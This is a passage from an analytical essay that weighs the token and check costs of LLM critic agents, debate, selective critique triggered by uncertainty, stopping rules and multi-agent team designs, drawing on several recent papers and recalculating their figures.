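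Yang and colleagues publish much lower figures, 1.34 million tokens for the pipeline and 1.84 million for the discussion. They compare both designs with a single attempt, so their averages are lowered by gains that retries alone would have brought with few tokens. The 5.5 million figure is the relevant one for someone who already has a single agent with retries and is considering adding critics.

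Of the two changes that raised the pipeline's accuracy to 86.3%, improving how the critique reached the solver used tokens far more efficiently than adding more critique. Putting the critique into the solver's working context added about 22,000 tokens per problem, or 2 million for each extra problem solved. Allowing more rounds of review added about 157,000 tokens per problem, or 14 million for each extra problem solved.

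### When the price is worth paying

At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, each extra problem solved costs $5.50 with critique and 14 cents with retries. Few people would pay $5.50 for a correct homework answer, but a company might pay it to avoid a faulty change to its payment system.

The number of tokens needed to solve one more problem also depends on difficulty. The pipeline's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than that of the single agent with retries on the seventh of the benchmark's ten difficulty tiers, and about two points higher on the second. If the pipeline used its average number of tokens on every problem, each extra solved problem would take about 2.2 million tokens on the seventh tier and 18 million on the second. The true difference is probably smaller, since hard problems tend to take more tokens, but critics are still a poor use of tokens on easy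 problems.

When checks are expensive, the shared discussion can be cheaper than the single agent with retries, because it used 1.35 evaluator checks per problem rather than 1.69. If a check costs more than about 1.7 million tokens, or $1.67 at the invented price, the savings on checks cover the discussion's extra tokens, and it solves more problems at no extra cost. Having an expert read a proof costs far more than that. Expensive checks make the pipeline less attractive, because it needed 2.19 checks per problem.

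Yang and colleagues instead divide the total cost of tokens and checks by the share of problems solved, which can be misleading. By that measure, the single attempt beats the shared discussion until a check costs as much as about 2.7 million tokens, because the measure leaves out the cost of failing to solve the 43% of problems that the single attempt misses. A better method is to decide how much a correct answer is worth and compare that with the cost of getting one more.

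These calculations don't show that critique is the most efficient way to get the extra answers, because the experiment didn't compare it with a majority vote. The result also depends on the model. With Gemma 3 27B, the shared discussion used 130 model calls per problem but solved fewer problems than the single agent with retries, which used seven.

### Calling the critic only at doubtful steps

An agent may take dozens of steps in a long task, most of them routine, so a critic that reviews every step spends much of its time on decisions that were never in doubt. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) calls the critic only when the agent seems unsure what to do next.

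The method needs a list of the possible actions at each step. The agent's model assigns each action a probability, and the system uses these probabilities to calculate two signs of uncertainty. The first is entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, scaled from 0 when one action has all the probability to 1 when all actions are equally likely. The second is whether the two most likely actions have nearly equal probabilities. The score is the entropy, plus 1 if there is a near tie, and the critic steps in when the score exceeds a set threshold.

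For example, if two of four actions each have a 48% probability and the other two each have 2%, the entropy is 0.62, and the tie raises the score to 1.62. If one action has 94% and the others have 2% each, the score is 0.21. With a threshold of 1, the system would call the critic only in the first case.

A critic should step in when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Park and colleagues approximate the benefit as the chance that the agent's choice is wrong, times the chance that the critic corrects it, times the value of a correction. Suppose the critic corrects half of the wrong choices, a correction raises the chance of completing the task by 20 percentage points, and the cost of a call equals the value of a 2-point increase in that chance. The agent should then call the critic when its choice has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, since 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.2.

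This approximation leaves out the harm from false alarms, even though the system carries out any valid action the critic suggests. If the critic also replaced one right choice in ten with a wrong one, and each of those mistakes lost 20 points, the threshold in the example would rise from 20% to 33%. The method also assumes that the agent's probabilities reflect its real chance of being right. When the agent is confidently wrong, neither sign of doubt appears, so the system doesn't call the critic.

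In ALFWorld, the simulated household described earlier, the method raised success from 24.6% to 78.3% while using about as many tokens as ReAct, a standard agent design without a critic. A 7-billion-parameter agent with a 3-billion-parameter critic performed about as well as a 14-billion-parameter agent alone. But the method also trained the agent on its own successful runs, updating it after every ten successes. The increase to 78.3% therefore reflects both selective critique and training, and shouldn't be expected from the threshold alone.

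### Cases where the votes agree on a wrong answer

For questions with a single answer, the simplest sign of doubt is disagreement among independent attempts. Hu and colleagues tested whether such disagreement identifies the questions where a debate would correct the answer. The table shows the results of Llama-3.1-8B's debates on the 300 MuSiQue questions, grouped by how its three votes had split.

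| The three votes | Questions | Only debate right | Only vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Debating only when all three answers differed raised accuracy to 45.0%, compared with 43.7% for debating every question. For Ministral-3-8B, the same rule scored 50.7%, compared with 49.0% for the vote, its best single method. Both improvements are small enough to be due to chance, but the rule does save money. By Hu and colleagues' costs per question, 10,000 questions cost about $13 with votes alone, $21 with debates where all the votes differ, and $32 with a debate on every question. (Their own estimate for the selective rule is $16, which seems to count too few calls.)

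Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement shows where debate is safe, but not where it is useful. For Llama, debate corrected the answers to 47 questions, and at least two votes had agreed on 31 of them. A rule that starts a debate only when all three answers differ would miss all 31. The abstract describes these 31 as unanimous but wrong, but the table shows that only 17 were.

Debate is "safe" when the votes disagree mainly because few of the voted answers are right. When Llama's three votes all differed, the vote was right on only 12 of the 74 questions. Ministral's vote was right on 18 of 93 such questions, and debate lost nine of those right answers, but it lost only about one in nine of the right answers on which Ministral's votes had all agreed. So disagreement doesn't make debate less likely to spoil a right answer. Having fewer right answers to lose is also why critics help weak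 solvers more than strong ones.

For both models, choosing the best method for each question would have raised accuracy by about 14 points over the best single method. Hu and colleagues treat this as the amount a better rule for choosing methods could gain, but part of it is luck. Running one method several times with random sampling, and counting a question as correct if any run got it right, would also raise the score, even though nothing about the question would show in advance which run to trust.

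In another test, Llama had to challenge its own answers to the 127 questions with unanimous votes. For each answer, it gave one reason the answer might be wrong and then decided whether to change or keep it. It changed all 127 answers, 66 of which had been right. The prompt may have caused this, since the model had to name a possible fault before it could keep an answer. Because the model made the same decision every time, its decisions can't be used to identify which questions need a debate.

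A developer could send every disagreement to a critic, along with a random sample of the unanimous answers. Checking that sample against reliable answers would show how often unanimous answers are wrong on the developer's own tasks. If they are often wrong, a vote isn't a good way to decide when to use the critic, and running a test or searching the sources would be more useful than getting another opinion from the same model.

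### Deciding when to stop

Another round of critique is worth running only if its expected gain exceeds its cost. The gain usually shrinks as accuracy rises. With the invented critic from the first section, a solver that starts at 60% accuracy gains 5 points in the first round, 3.75 in the second and 2.8 in the third. Its accuracy would approach 80% but never pass it, even if the critic's error rates stayed the same.

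The retries in the Argonne experiment show a similar decline. After one failure, the single agent and the shared discussion each solved 37% of the remaining problems, but after two failures they solved only 21% and 20%. A third submission added 5.6 percentage points to the single agent's overall result and 2.7 to the discussion's, because the discussion had fewer problems left to solve. Each retry followed a reliable verdict that the answer was wrong, so a loop that relies on its own critic should probably stop sooner.

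Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs*, train a model to decide when to stop revising a draft. This controller picks an agent to write the first draft, then either accepts the draft or sends it, with feedback, to an agent of its choice. The process repeats until the controller accepts a draft or reaches a turn limit.

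In training, the controller earns half a point for judging a draft correctly and half a point for choosing an agent that then solves the problem. The system can subtract a penalty for using an expensive agent. With a penalty of 0.1, for example, the strongest agent is worth choosing only if its chance of success is more than 20 percentage points higher than that of an agent with no penalty, because solving the problem earns only half a point.

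Fang and colleagues report that the controller beat earlier methods on seven reasoning benchmarks and came much closer than they did to the strongest agent's accuracy, while sending fewer than 25% of its calls to that agent. This is useful when the strongest agent is expensive or in short supply. The result doesn't show that the loop is better than the strongest agent working alone. The share of calls also can't be read as the share of cost, because calls vary in length and price.

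Like the reward for DeepSeek's first proof critic, the controller's reward doesn't measure whether the written feedback identifies the real error. The controller is also given only the question and the latest draft, so it can't detect that the agents are repeating themselves or that an earlier draft was better. If the system kept a separate record of past drafts, it could stop when an answer comes back unchanged and return the draft that did best on any available test.

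### When more agents help

Critics are only one way to use additional agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team across six benchmarks and nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In independent teams, agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without a vote. In a second kind, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In a third, peers debated. Hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with messages between peers. The table shows average success on five of the benchmarks, with some figures for independent agents calculated from the published changes.

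| Task | One agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Peer debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |

On the sixth benchmark, which consists of tasks at a computer's command line, an orchestrator lowered success from 34% to 28%.

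Financial analysis improved because agents could research news, company filings and operations at the same time. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order, so splitting them up added unnecessary work. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. With an orchestrator, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third made progress on the task. An orchestrated team took 28 turns on average, compared with seven for one agent.

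The study put error amplification at 17.2 times the single agent's level for independent agents, 7.8 for peer debate, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 with an orchestrator. These are estimates, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the increase was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Once the analysis accounted for other differences between the teams, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success. The pattern still fits the idea that checking one another's work limits errors, but it is much weaker evidence for critics than the 17.2 figure suggests.

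The study also suggests that using a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This agrees with the earlier finding that critics help strong solvers less, but the cutoff is rough. Peer debate improved results on the office tasks even though a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and an orchestrator worsened results on the command-line tasks even though a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The statistical term behind the cutoff was also not significant after stricter checks. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so each of their results has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

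The same rules may not hold for other tasks. The formula in an earlier version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which used four benchmarks, explained 51% of the variation in results. With six benchmarks, the figure fell to 37%. Kim and Liu (2026) write in their Google Research summary, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, that the method picks the best design for 87% of unseen tasks. In the current paper, the 87% refers to configurations left out of the fit but drawn from the same benchmarks, so it isn't evidence about new kinds of task.

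The comparison of token use is also unclear. The paper says that all the systems had the same budget of reasoning tokens, but it reports that a single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as orchestrated teams, even though their success rates were nearly the same. That couldn't happen if they had used the same number of tokens. Because the independent teams didn't vote on their answers, the study also can't show whether several independent attempts and a vote would have done as well as coordination.

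In one of its smaller experiments, on web research with an orchestrator, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. This held for all three companies' models. Cloudflare uses its most expensive models in the coordinating role, but its coordinator judges findings and doesn't assign the research. A developer with money for one better model could test it in each role before deciding where to use it.

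Team size is also worth testing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then declined, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five with an orchestrator. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that agents building applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, though, so a team of eight isn't necessarily the cheapest. Eight agents using 50,000 tokens each use twice as many in total as three using about 67,000 each, so it is more useful to compare teams by the total cost of a correct result.
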